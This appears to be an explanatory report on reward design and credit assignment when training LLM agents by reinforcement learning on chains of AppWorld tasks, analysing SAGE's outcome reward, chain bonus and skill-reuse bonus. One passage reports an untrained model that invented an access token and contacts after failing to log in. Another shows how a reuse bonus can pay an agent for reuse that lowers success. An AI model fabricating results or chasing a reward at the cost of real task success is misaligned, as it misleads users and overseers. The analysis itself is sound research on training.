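# Reward design for sequential tasks in LLM agent training: credit assignment across steps

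## How an agent is trained on a chain of tasks

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software in which it can act, such as a Python interpreter, a web browser or a set of apps. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Reward design is the choice of what the program scores. For a single task, the obvious choice is to score whether the agent finished it. A sequence of tasks gives the developer more options, because the agent can carry something from one task to the next, such as a function it wrote earlier. The developer can reward only finished tasks, add a bonus when every task in the sequence succeeds, or reward the reuse itself, and these choices reinforce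 different behaviour.

The underlying problem is credit assignment, which means deciding how much of a reward each earlier action receives. The reward usually arrives at the end, after dozens of actions, some helpful and some harmful. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveyed work on this problem for language models and counted 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 31 deal wholly or partly with agents. Far fewer researchers have studied how to assign credit across tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did so with a training system called SAGE, which they used to compare several rewards.

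### Steps, rollouts and rewards

In each step, an agent's model writes a message, typically some reasoning followed by a piece of code, and the environment runs the code and returns the output. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, write the record of these steps as a sequence $a_1, e_1, a_2, e_2, \dots$, where each $a$ is the tokens (words or fragments of words) the model produced in a step and each $e$ is the text that came back. A complete record is called a rollout. It ends when the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps or room for text.

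The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model treated as a rule for acting, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training changes. Given everything in the rollout so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next token. The model samples each token at random from these probabilities, so eight attempts at the same task give eight different rollouts, and training depends on those differences.

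SAGE's environment is AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024), which simulates nine everyday apps, including Spotify, Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo, and about a hundred fictitious users. The agent operates the apps by writing Python code that calls their 457 APIs, the functions an app offers to other programs. According to *ProST* (2025), an average task involves 1.8 apps, 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code.

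AppWorld suits the study of chains because its 750 tasks come in 250 scenarios of three. (Pu and colleagues list 735 tasks, with 90 in the training set where older papers have 105.) Each scenario is a template. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a later extension of the benchmark, gives the example of ordering a shirt on Amazon, with the colour and size left open. A generator program fills in the blanks, picks the user whose accounts the agent will handle, prepares the databases and supplies the tests. Tasks from the same scenario therefore require nearly the same work on different data. The larger of the two test sets, Test-Challenge, also requires apps that never appear in training.

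After a rollout, unit tests inspect the final state of the databases. According to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), they check that the agent made the required changes and no others, and that it gave the right answer if the task asked for one. An outcome reward, which depends only on how much of the task the agent completed, can be computed directly from these tests. Pu and colleagues give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues start from the fraction of the task completed.

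Two scores summarise performance on AppWorld. Task Goal Completion (TGC) is the percentage of tasks in which every test passes, and Scenario Goal Completion (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which all three tasks pass. An agent that solved exactly two tasks in every scenario would have a TGC of 67% and an SGC of zero. In practice, the tasks in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the older model GPT-4o solved 48.8% of the tasks in the Test-Normal set and 32.1% of the scenarios. If its successes had been independent, it would have solved about 12% of the scenarios. Wang and colleagues read SGC as a measure of how well skills transfer between similar tasks, but an agent that remembers nothing from one task to the next can also raise its SGC by becoming more consistent.

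### From a reward to a change in the model

Most current methods for this training belong to the policy-gradient family. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces them to one expression, here with the advantage as the score:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text up to some point in a rollout and $a_t$ is what the model wrote next. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that $a_t$ becomes more likely after $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ is a number that sets the sign and size of the move. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero produces no update.

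An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the expected reward. Without the baseline, and with rewards of 0 and 1, a failed attempt would not change the model, and every success would be reinforced equally, however easy the task. Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being judged.

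The methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without the second model. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and takes their average reward as the baseline. For attempt $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ the advantage is

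$$\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \bar r)\,/\,\sigma$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Take four attempts at one task, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, +1, −1 and −1. Now suppose that the four attempts contain 600, 900, 400 and 2,000 tokens of the model's own writing. Each of the 600 tokens in the first attempt gets the number +1, and each of the 2,000 tokens in the fourth gets −1. The text that the environment returned gets nothing, since the model did not write it. (The original GRPO objective also averages over the length of each attempt, so one token in the fourth attempt moves the parameters less than one token in the third, although both carry the same −1.)

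Giving every step the same number is crude. The fourth attempt may have had twenty sound steps and one fatal one, and GRPO makes all twenty-one less likely. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at the third step, and dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Training can correct for this only by comparing many groups, so that steps found mostly in good attempts become more likely over time and those found mostly in bad attempts become less likely. Several methods divide the credit more finely within a task, but SAGE keeps the single number.

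If all attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $n$ contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. For a hard task with $p = 0.05$, Pu and colleagues calculate that a group of eight is mixed 34% of the time and a group of 32 is mixed 81% of the time. With small groups, the hardest tasks therefore provide no signal in most updates, which is one reason developers are tempted to add further rewards.

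SAGE also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, following earlier work on AppWorld. In the example, the advantages then become +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A larger learning rate would undo this change within a single group, but leaving out the division also changes how much tasks of different difficulty count relative to each other. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised the division for weighting questions differently according to their difficulty. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derived that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the strength of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. If the contrast between good and bad attempts is otherwise equal, a group of eight with a single success therefore gives an update about 66% as strong as that of an evenly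 split group under standard GRPO, and about 44% as strong without the division. Rare successes on hard tasks thus count for less in SAGE than under the original formula.

### The skill library

A skill is something reusable that the agent saves while it works. In *SkillRL* (2026), a skill is a written strategy, stored as a short name, a principle and the conditions under which the principle applies. In SAGE, a skill is a Python function that the agent can run, and the skill library stores these functions.

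Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Spotify login. An ordinary agent writes a few lines of code that look up the Spotify password in the user's list of passwords and then call the login API with the user's email address. This code is used once and not saved. The skill library agent puts the same operations in a function named `spotify_login`, which takes the email address as input, fetches the password, logs in and returns the result. In the same step, the agent calls the function with the current user's address. The call does the work needed for the current task, and the function could be reused for any other user with a Spotify account.

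Earlier agents with skill libraries usually finished a task before extracting skills from it. Wang and colleagues combined the two steps because a separate round of skill writing would lengthen rollouts that already strain the model's context limit, and would give the model a second task to learn.

At each step the agent can call a function from the library, write a new one and call it immediately, repair a function that has failed, or use the APIs directly where a function would be pointless. A function that runs without an error goes into the library. The prompt also includes rules meant to keep functions general. A function's name should describe a kind of job (`spotify_get_songs_by_genre` rather than `get_pop_songs`), its inputs should carry the details that vary, and it has to do more than return the result of one API call.

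The condition for saving a function to the library is weak, since a function that runs without errors can be saved even if it returns the wrong list of contacts. The library's rules don't distinguish useful skills from useless ones, so any incentive to write useful ones has to come from the reward.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which could not work in this way from a prompt alone. In one recorded attempt, it repeatedly failed to log in to the phone app, then made up an access token and carried on with invented contacts. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given examples. They had a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, work through the three tasks of each training scenario in order, with up to ten tries per task. They kept the scenarios in which at least the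 first two tasks succeeded, which gave 1,129 examples. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so SAGE's agent already had Claude's habits of writing and calling functions before it received any reward.

### Sequential rollout

In ordinary GRPO training, each attempt covers one task, so a function saved during the attempt is never tested on another task. SAGE's main change is sequential rollout, which extends each attempt over a task chain of two or more related tasks. The agent does the tasks in order and keeps its library of saved functions from one to the next. Wang and colleagues mostly used chains of two because longer ones take more compute.

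1. The training program takes a scenario and draws two of its three tasks, task 1 and task 2.
2. The agent attempts task 1 with an empty library. Functions that run without an error are added as it goes.
3. AppWorld's tests score task 1.
4. The agent attempts task 2. Its prompt now contains the functions saved during task 1.
5. The tests score task 2.
6. Seven more attempts at the same chain run in the same way, each with its own library, which starts empty.
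7. The program computes advantages for the eight attempts at task 1 and, separately, for the eight attempts at task 2.

Each update uses all 24 of the easier training scenarios in this procedure, for a total of 24 × 2 × 8 = 384 attempts at single tasks. Task 2 cannot begin until task 1 has ended, so collecting a given number of attempts takes about twice as long as in ordinary training.

One chain recorded after training shows what the procedure is meant to produce. In task 1, the agent had to send a phone message to those of the user's parents and siblings who had no Venmo account. It took more than a dozen steps, many of them spent reading documentation, and wrote five functions to log in to the phone app, find contacts by relationship, log in to Venmo, check who had an account there and send the messages. In task 2, the agent had to send a similar message to siblings and roommates. It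 finished with five calls, one to each saved function.

The separate calculation in item 7 matters for everything that follows. If $R_i^k$ is the reward of attempt $i$ for the task at position $k$ in the chain, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i^k = R_i^k - \text{mean}(R_1^k, \dots, R_8^k)$$

and it applies to the tokens that the model wrote during that task and to no others. The table works this out for a smaller group of four attempts, A to D, with a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for a failed one.

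| Attempt | Reward, task 1 | Advantage of every token in task 1 | Reward, task 2 | Advantage of every token in task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The comparison at position 2 differs from standard GRPO because attempts at task 2 start from different libraries. Attempts at task 1 all start from the same text, so any difference in reward comes from what the model did and from chance. Suppose that half of the attempts at task 2 inherit good functions and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half inherit faulty ones and succeed 20% of the time. The baseline is then about 0.5 for all of them. A success earns +0.5 in either case, although it exceeds the expected reward by only 0.2 with good functions and by 0.8 with faulty ones.

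The unequal starts mainly add noise to the update and do not consistently bias it. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's average is equivalent to subtracting the average of the other attempts and rescaling by a constant. The other attempts do not depend on what the agent does in this one, so their average meets the textbook's condition for a harmless baseline. The lack of bias is only approximate, because SAGE keeps the division by length. Wang and colleagues suspect that the noise grows in longer chains, where the libraries have more time to diverge.

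The columns for task 1 show a more serious problem. Suppose attempt A wrote a function in task 1 that made task 2 easy, and attempt B wrote one that worked once and then broke on the new data. Both functions receive +0.5, because both attempts finished task 1. Suppose also that attempt C wrote the best function of the four but failed task 1 over an unrelated detail. Training makes the agent less likely to write that function, even though it was saved to the library and attempt C completed task 2 by using it. Task 2's reward does make the agent more likely to call saved functions, because those calls happen during task 2, but it isn't applied to the tokens that wrote the functions.

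Wang and colleagues built sequential rollout so that success in a later task could reward the writing of a skill in an earlier one. Running the tasks in order makes it possible to observe that success. But when each position in the chain has its own advantage, later success affects the training of the earlier tokens only if the reward for task 1 includes something about task 2. The question for each scheme is therefore whether it ever rewards writing a good skill in task 1.

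## Rewards for finished tasks and for finished chains

Wang and colleagues trained SAGE's agent with three different rewards. One adds a bonus for reusing a skill, so the developer has to track which functions the agent called. The other two, the outcome reward and the chain bonus, need only the results of AppWorld's tests. The chain bonus is an extra reward given when both tasks in the chain succeed. Wang and colleagues included it to test whether rewarding finished chains is enough, without tracking skill use.

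### The two formulas

Let $r^1$ and $r^2$ be the fractions of task 1 and task 2 that the agent completed, each between 0 and 1. The outcome rewards are

$$R^1 = r^1, \qquad R^2 = r^2$$

and with the chain bonus they become

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1], \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only when the agent has completed both tasks in full. In that case, each task earns 2 instead of 1. Under both schemes, an agent that ends a task without writing any code receives a penalty of −1.

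An agent can't earn part of the chain bonus. If it finishes task 1 and completes 90% of task 2, it earns 1 and 0.9 under either scheme. Completing the last 10% adds 0.1 to the total for both tasks under the outcome reward and 2.1 under the chain bonus. This can change which approach to task 2 earns more reward. Suppose task 1 has succeeded, and the agent can either complete 90% of task 2 for certain or take a riskier route that completes all of it half the time and 40% otherwise. The outcome reward for task 2 averages 0.9 for the cautious route and 0.7 for the risky one. The chain bonus raises the risky route's average to 1.2 and leaves the cautious route's at 0.9. Since Task Goal Completion counts only fully completed tasks, the chain bonus is closer to the measure developers use to compare agents.

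In the earlier group of four attempts, A finishes both tasks, B only the first, C only the second and D neither. Their results for task 1 are as follows.

| Attempt | Tasks finished | Outcome reward, task 1 | Advantage | Reward with chain bonus, task 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | 1 | +0.5 | 2 | +1.25 |
| B | task 1 only | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | task 2 only | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
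| D | neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |

The chain bonus separates A from B, because A's success in task 2 now raises the reward for task 1. C wrote the best function of the four but gets no bonus, because the bonus requires success in both tasks and C failed the first. C's advantage therefore falls from −0.5 to −0.75, the same as D's.

### The pull towards reuse in task 2

A simple probability model illustrates how each scheme affects an agent's decision whether to reuse a skill. The calculations are this report's own, and the probabilities are made up. The agent finishes task 1 with probability $p$. It finishes task 2 with probability $u$ if it reuses a saved function and $n$ if it doesn't. Partial completion counts as zero, and for now the result of task 1 doesn't affect $u$ or $n$.

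Under the outcome reward, reusing a skill earns $u$ on average and working without one earns $n$. The difference, $u - n$, is the pull towards reuse. Under the chain bonus, an attempt that reuses a skill earns 1 with probability $u$ and a further 1 with probability $pu$, which makes $(1+p)u$ on average. An attempt without reuse earns $(1+p)n$. The pull is then

$$(1+p)u - (1+p)n = (1+p)(u-n)$$

Let $p$ and $n$ both be 0.6. While the agent's functions are still unreliable, $u$ might be 0.5. The pull is then −0.10 under the outcome reward and −0.16 under the chain bonus, so both schemes discourage reuse, the chain bonus more strongly. Once the functions have improved and $u$ has risen to 0.7, the pull is +0.10 under the outcome reward and +0.16 under the chain bonus. Because $1+p$ is never negative, the bonus enlarges the pull without reversing its sign. Early in training, when skills are at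 their worst, that pull may well discourage their use. The same factor applies to everything else that affects success in task 2, such as reading the documentation first, so the bonus isn't specific to reuse.

The pull is the difference between the average advantages of attempts with and without skill reuse, so GRPO can act on it only when a group contains both. In a group of eight where two attempts reuse a skill and $u$ is 0.5, the average outcome reward is 0.575. The expected advantage is −0.075 for the two attempts with reuse and +0.025 for the other six, a difference of 0.10. If no attempt in the group reuses a skill, the update barely changes how often the agent reuses skills. An agent that has nearly stopped reusing skills therefore gets few updates that favor reuse, even after the skills have become reliable.

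Wang and colleagues tested each version of their agent twice, once with its skill library and once with the library kept empty. Before any training, the model solved 30.7% of the Test-Normal tasks with the library and 34.7% without it. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 55.2% with the library and 54.8% without it, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. These averages include the first task of every scenario, for which the library is always empty, and any later task in which the agent did not use its library, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of $u - n$. The pull therefore seems to have been close to zero when reinforcement learning started, in which case multiplying it by 1.6 makes little difference.

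The fine-tuned agent needed 11.4 steps per task with its skill library and 13.5 without it. Neither reward is higher when the agent takes fewer steps, except in the rare attempt that would otherwise have hit the 40-step limit or filled the context window.

The agent trained with the chain bonus ended up reusing skills less than the one trained on outcomes alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that, early in training, the agent completed many chains without using skills, and that the bonus then reinforced working without them. In the model, however, if attempts with and without reuse succeed equally often, both have an expected advantage of zero, however common either is. Attempts without reuse receive more of the bonus in total because there are more of them, but the baseline already accounts for that. The bonus would systematically discourage skill use only if $u$ were lower than $n$, and the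 two were about equal in the library comparison. The skills may have done worse on the training tasks than on the test tasks, or chance may have played a part.

The chain bonus makes the reward noisier. With success rates of 0.6 in both tasks, it raises the standard deviation of the reward for task 2 by 78%, from 0.49 to 0.87, while the pull grows by only 60%. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would leave the pull slightly weaker than it was without the bonus. SAGE skips this division, so both the larger pull and the larger noise affect training.

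The factor $1+p$ also varies between scenarios. The bonus multiplies the pull by 1.9 in an easy scenario, where the agent finishes task 1 nine times in ten, but by only 1.1 in a hard one, where it finishes task 1 once in ten. The bonus therefore shifts training further towards scenarios the agent can already do.

### Credit for writing a skill in task 1

The Spotify login function can take the email address as an input or have the current user's address hard-coded. Both versions work equally well in task 1, but only the first can be useful in task 2, where the accounts belong to someone else.

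Under the outcome reward, the two versions receive the same credit for task 1, since success in task 2 adds nothing to it. If writing a general function has any drawback, such as extra tokens or an extra chance of a bug, the outcome reward discourages it. For example, if writing one lowers the chance of finishing task 1 by two percentage points, the expected credit falls by 0.02, however much the function would have helped later. The instructions in the prompt and the habits copied from Claude during fine-tuning still favour general functions, but the outcome reward does not reinforce that preference.

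Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, faced the same difficulty with an agent that writes a skill after each task and stores it in a permanent library. Ideally, they note, the reward for writing a skill would measure how much it improves future tasks, but that isn't known at the time of the update. They instead use the result of the current task minus the past success rate of the best skill the agent had retrieved for it. If that rate is 0.6, a success earns the new skill +0.4 and a failure earns it −0.6. This rewards a skill for coming from an unusually successful attempt, which is quite different from rewarding it for being useful in other tasks. A task chain makes this substitute less necessary, because a related task follows within the same rollout and its result is known before the update. SAGE's outcome reward for task 1 doesn't use that result.

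The chain bonus makes the reward for task 1 depend on the outcome of task 2. Let $p$ be the chance of finishing task 1 and $q$ the chance of finishing task 2. The expected reward for task 1 is then $p(1+q)$, so a skill that raises $q$ by $g$ raises this reward by $pg$. With $p = 0.6$ and $g = 0.1$, writing the skill adds 0.06 to the expected reward. The skill produces an extra 0.1 finished tasks per chain, but the bonus counts only those that follow a successful task 1.

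The amount $g$ depends on what the agent does in task 2. A saved function helps only if the agent calls it, so $g$ equals the share of attempts that call the function multiplied by $u - n$. If calling it raises the success rate by 0.1 but the agent does so in only 30% of its attempts, $g$ is 0.03 and the credit for writing falls to 0.018. If calling the function still lowers the success rate, the credit is negative and training discourages the agent from writing it. So under the chain bonus, the agent has to be fairly good at using skills before it has a reason to write them.

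The credit can also cover some of the cost of writing. If a general function lowers the chance of finishing task 1 by $c$, the chain bonus favours writing it as long as

$$c < \frac{pg}{1+q+g}$$

With $p$ and $q$ at 0.6 and $g$ at 0.1, the limit is about 0.035. Counting finished tasks across the whole chain would justify a loss of up to 0.1, while the outcome reward for task 1 justifies none.

Most of the bonus for task 1 does not depend on the skill. In the example, an agent that succeeds at task 1 goes on to finish task 2 with probability 0.7 if it wrote a good function and 0.6 if it wrote a useless one, so on average it would get six sevenths of the bonus even with the useless function. The bonus also goes to every token the agent wrote in task 1, including the documentation lookups and any functions that it never called again.

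Teams of models that share one final reward have the same problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes pairs of models that work together on mathematics problems, where the solver sometimes does better alone than with its partner. Both models receive the same signal from the shared reward, even when one has contributed little or made the result worse. Like the partner, the agent working on task 1 of a chain receives the bonus whenever the agent working on task 2 succeeds, even if the second agent had to ignore the library to succeed.

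The signal is weak. By a rough calculation, if the skill is present in half of the attempts, training would need about 3,400 attempts at task 1 for a difference of 0.06 to reach twice its standard error. SAGE collects 192 per update, so this takes about 18 updates. Wang and colleagues took their best model after 75 updates, or 14,400 attempts. If the agent reuses skills only 30% of the time, the difference falls to 0.018 and training would need about 37,000 attempts. By the same calculation, the pull of 0.16 towards reuse in task 2 needs fewer than 500. Policy-gradient training updates the parameters without requiring statistical significance, but the comparison roughly indicates how much more slowly the chain bonus would teach an agent to write skills than to use them.

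Testing each skill more than once can reduce this noise. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a Python tool from four worked examples of a problem type. A copy of the model then uses the tool to try to answer 16 other questions that are harder than the examples. The main part of the reward for writing the tool is the fraction of questions the copy answers correctly, and an answer counts only if the copy called the tool successfully. This condition also removes the background reward a writer would otherwise get when the copy ignores a bad tool and works out the answer by itself. With a success rate of 0.6, the result of a single later task has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the average of 16 independent results has a standard deviation of 0.12. Running 16 tests is practical here because each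 one is a short question. In AppWorld, where one task takes a dozen steps or more, testing every attempt's library 16 times would multiply the computation needed for training several times over.

Failure in task 1 need not rule out a reward for writing skills either. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to maintain the library for an agent whose parameters stay fixed. The paper describes the feedback on this model's decisions as indirect and delayed, since only later, related tasks reveal whether a skill was worth saving. The task-based part of the reward is the average success over every task in the sequence except the first, which starts with an empty library. Attempt C would do well under this rule, because its failure in task 1 wouldn't enter the average. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally to giving one return for a whole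 sequence both to the work on a task and to the writing of skills. It argues that this confuses how well the agent solved the task with how well its skills transfer. *SkillRise* can reward the two separately because its agent writes skills in a separate phase after each task. In SAGE, the code that defines a function is also part of the work on the task, so skill writing has no separate phase.

The chain bonus can also give a negative advantage to an attempt that succeeded at task 1. In a group of eight, suppose six attempts finish both tasks, one finishes only task 1 and one finishes neither. Under the outcome reward, the average reward for task 1 is 0.875, and the attempt that finished only task 1 has an advantage of +0.125. Under the chain bonus, the average rises to 1.625 and the same attempt has an advantage of −0.625. Training then makes its steps in task 1 less likely, even though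 they completed the task. If the two tasks are independent and equally difficult, an attempt that finishes only task 1 will usually get a negative advantage once the success rate on each task passes 62%.

In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when developers combine a reward for correct answers with a penalty for long ones. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and the penalty reduces the rewards of those three from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer's reward is then below the group's average, so its advantage drops from +1 to −0.17. According to them, this is why models lose accuracy when developers train them to be brief. Their method compares correct answers only with each other. On easy mathematics questions, it reduced length by 77% and performance by 1.1%, while the next best method reduced length by 68% and performance by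 4.3%.

Under the chain bonus, training still favours finishing task 1 when averaged over many groups, despite the negative advantage. The attempt that failed both tasks has an advantage of −1.625, so finishing task 1 scores a full point better than failing it, as it does under the outcome reward. But individual updates will often penalise sound work on one task because something went wrong in the next.

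The bonus has a clearer benefit in easy scenarios. If the agent finishes task 1 with probability 0.95, all eight attempts in a group succeed 66% of the time, and in those groups the outcome reward gives task 1 no training signal. With the chain bonus, the attempts' rewards still differ according to their results in task 2, and the work on task 1 can only have influenced those results through the saved functions. Since every attempt finished task 1, only luck in task 2 still obscures the differences between those functions.

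### Successes that come together

The chain bonus also favors agents whose successes fall in the same chain. An agent that finishes both tasks in 40% of its chains and neither task in the rest completes an average of 0.8 tasks per chain, while an agent that always finishes exactly one completes 1.0. These numbers are also their average total rewards when only outcomes count. With the bonus, a chain in which both tasks succeed earns 4, so the first agent's average rises to 1.6 while the second's stays at 1.0. The first agent now scores higher despite finishing fewer tasks. It would still score higher if it completed only 26% of its chains, finishing roughly half as many tasks as the second.

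The general formula explains why. If the agent finishes task 1 with probability $P_1$, task 2 with probability $P_2$ and both with probability $P_{12}$, the average total reward is

$$P_1 + P_2 + 2P_{12}$$

If the two results are independent, $P_{12}$ equals $P_1P_2$. If successes tend to occur together, $P_{12}$ is larger, and the total reward rises even though the agent finishes no more tasks.

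Economists call this preference correlation loving. Peter and Rey (2022), in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking*, consider a person who faces two possible losses, such as one of money and one of health. The person can choose a coin flip between one loss and the other, or a coin flip between both losses and neither. Someone who always prefers the first is correlation averse, and someone who always prefers the second is correlation loving. The chain bonus is correlation loving because a coin flip between finishing both tasks and finishing neither earns 2.0 on average, while finishing one task for certain earns 1.0. The outcome reward averages 1.0 in both cases. It is additive, meaning that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, showed that additive functions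 lack this kind of risk aversion. By the same logic, they are not correlation loving either.

SAGE gives each task its own reward and its own advantage instead of training on the total. If the second agent's single success falls equally often on either task, the first agent still earns more on each, 0.8 to 0.5. If that success always falls on task 1, the second agent earns more there, 1.0 to 0.8, and the first agent earns more only on task 2.

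Reusing a skill is one way that successes become correlated. Because the two tasks are alike, a function that found the right contacts in task 1 will probably find them in task 2, and one that returned the wrong list may do so again. This breaks the assumption that the result of task 1 has no bearing on $u$. Suppose a reused function succeeds 80% of the time if task 1 succeeded and 30% of the time if it failed. With $p = 0.6$, the average success rate is 60% with or without reuse, so the outcome reward gives no pull either way. Under the chain bonus, reuse earns 1.08 on average and working without a skill earns 0.96, a pull of +0.12 towards reuse. If both of the reused function's success rates were ten percentage points lower, reuse would do worse on average, and the pull would be −0.10 under the outcome reward and −0.04 under the chain bonus.

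So the chain bonus discourages unreliable skills more strongly than the outcome reward does only if their failures are unrelated to the result of task 1. If bad functions come mainly from attempts that had already failed, the bonus discourages reuse less than the outcome reward does, and may even encourage it. Wang and colleagues observed little reuse under the chain bonus, so there is no sign that this effect was large in their training.

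Whether a preference for joint success is a fault depends on what the tasks are for. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight and then a hotel for the same trip may have little use for one without the other, and Scenario Goal Completion also scores agents on joint success. If the tasks are separate errands for different people, as they are in AppWorld's scenarios, an agent that averages 0.8 completed tasks per chain is less useful than one that averages 1.0.

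## Rewards for reusing a skill

The third reward that Wang and colleagues tested, which they call the skill-integrated reward, adds a bonus only when the agent uses a skill from task 1 in task 2. This encourages reuse even when the agent's saved functions are no better than fresh code. Under the chain bonus, reuse earns more only if it makes success more likely.

### The two parts of the bonus

With $r^1$ and $r^2$ again as the completed fractions of the two tasks, the rewards are

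$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,S, \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,S$$

where $S$ is 1 if the agent used a skill from task 1 while working on task 2, and 0 otherwise. The bonus in $R^2$ rewards using a skill, and requires that task 2 succeeds. The bonus in $R^1$ rewards writing the skill, and requires that both tasks succeed. An agent that ends a task without writing any code gets −1, as under the other two schemes.

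The table lists the rewards for task 1 and task 2, in that order, with partial completion counted as zero.

| Task 1 | Task 2 | Skill from task 1 used | With reuse bonus | With chain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finished | finished | yes | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| finished | finished | no | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| finished | failed | yes or no | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| failed | finished | yes | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
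| failed | finished | no | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| failed | failed | yes or no | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The bonus for task 2 doesn't depend on success in task 1. Attempt C in the earlier group of four failed task 1 but finished task 2 with its saved function. It now gets a reward of 2 for task 2 instead of 1, so training reinforces the call to the function more strongly. Its reward for task 1 is still 0, and training still makes the agent less likely to write that function.

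Functions from a failed task are also more likely to be faulty. In the earlier example of correlated successes, reusing a function from a failed task 1 succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 60% without reuse. Calling it earns 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average, the same as ignoring it. If the bonus also required success in task 1, the call would earn only 0.3 and training would discourage it, provided the agent could recognise such functions from their code.

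### When reuse pays

In the two-task model, the agent finishes task 2 with probability $u$ if it reuses a skill and $n$ if it doesn't. A success with reuse now earns 2 and a success without it earns 1, so the pull towards reuse is

$$2u - n$$

This is positive whenever $u$ is greater than $n/2$, so reuse is worthwhile as long as it succeeds more than half as often as working from scratch.

Suppose $n$ is 0.6, as before, and $u$ is 0.5 while the agent's functions are still unreliable. The pull is +0.40, compared with −0.10 for the outcome reward and −0.16 for the chain bonus. In a group of eight attempts, two of which reuse a skill, the average reward is 0.7, and the expected advantage is +0.3 for those two and −0.1 for the other six. Training therefore makes calls to saved functions more common, whereas the other two rewards would make them rarer at this stage. This can be worth a temporary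 loss in performance, because an agent that never calls its functions gets no feedback on which of them work.

The same formula applies if the functions never improve. With $u$ at 0.4, the pull is +0.20. An agent that goes from never reusing skills to always reusing them raises its average reward for task 2 from 0.6 to 0.8 but finishes a third fewer of those tasks. The problem can also appear late in training, when the agent has become good at working without skills. If $n$ has risen to 0.9 and $u$ to 0.7, the pull is +0.50 even though reuse lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. The bonus can outweigh a loss of up to half of $n$, so it can outweigh larger losses on tasks the agent already does well without skills.

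Partial credit lowers the threshold further. If failed attempts complete half of the task on average, with or without reuse, working from scratch earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and reuse earns the same amount at a success rate of 0.2. Reuse therefore earns more once it succeeds more than a third as often as working from scratch.

A smaller bonus would allow less harm from reuse, but it would also do less to start the habit. With a bonus of $b$ in place of 1, reuse earns more reward when $u$ exceeds $n/(1+b)$. At $b = 0.1$ and $n = 0.6$, the threshold is about 0.55, which rules out both the harmful case, where $u$ is 0.4, and the early case, where $u$ is 0.5. A fixed bonus does not depend on whether a function will improve.

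In SAGE's results, reuse seems to have been well above the threshold throughout. By the earlier rough library comparison, $u$ and $n$ were both about 0.55 when reinforcement learning began, so the reuse bonus added an incentive of about 0.55 to reuse skills, while the outcome reward added almost none. Even the untrained model, which did worse with the library, was probably above the threshold. Its loss was four points overall, or six excluding the first task of each scenario, which has no library. If the agent used skills in only half of the remaining tasks, the loss on the tasks where it used them would be about 12 points, or roughly 23% against 35%.

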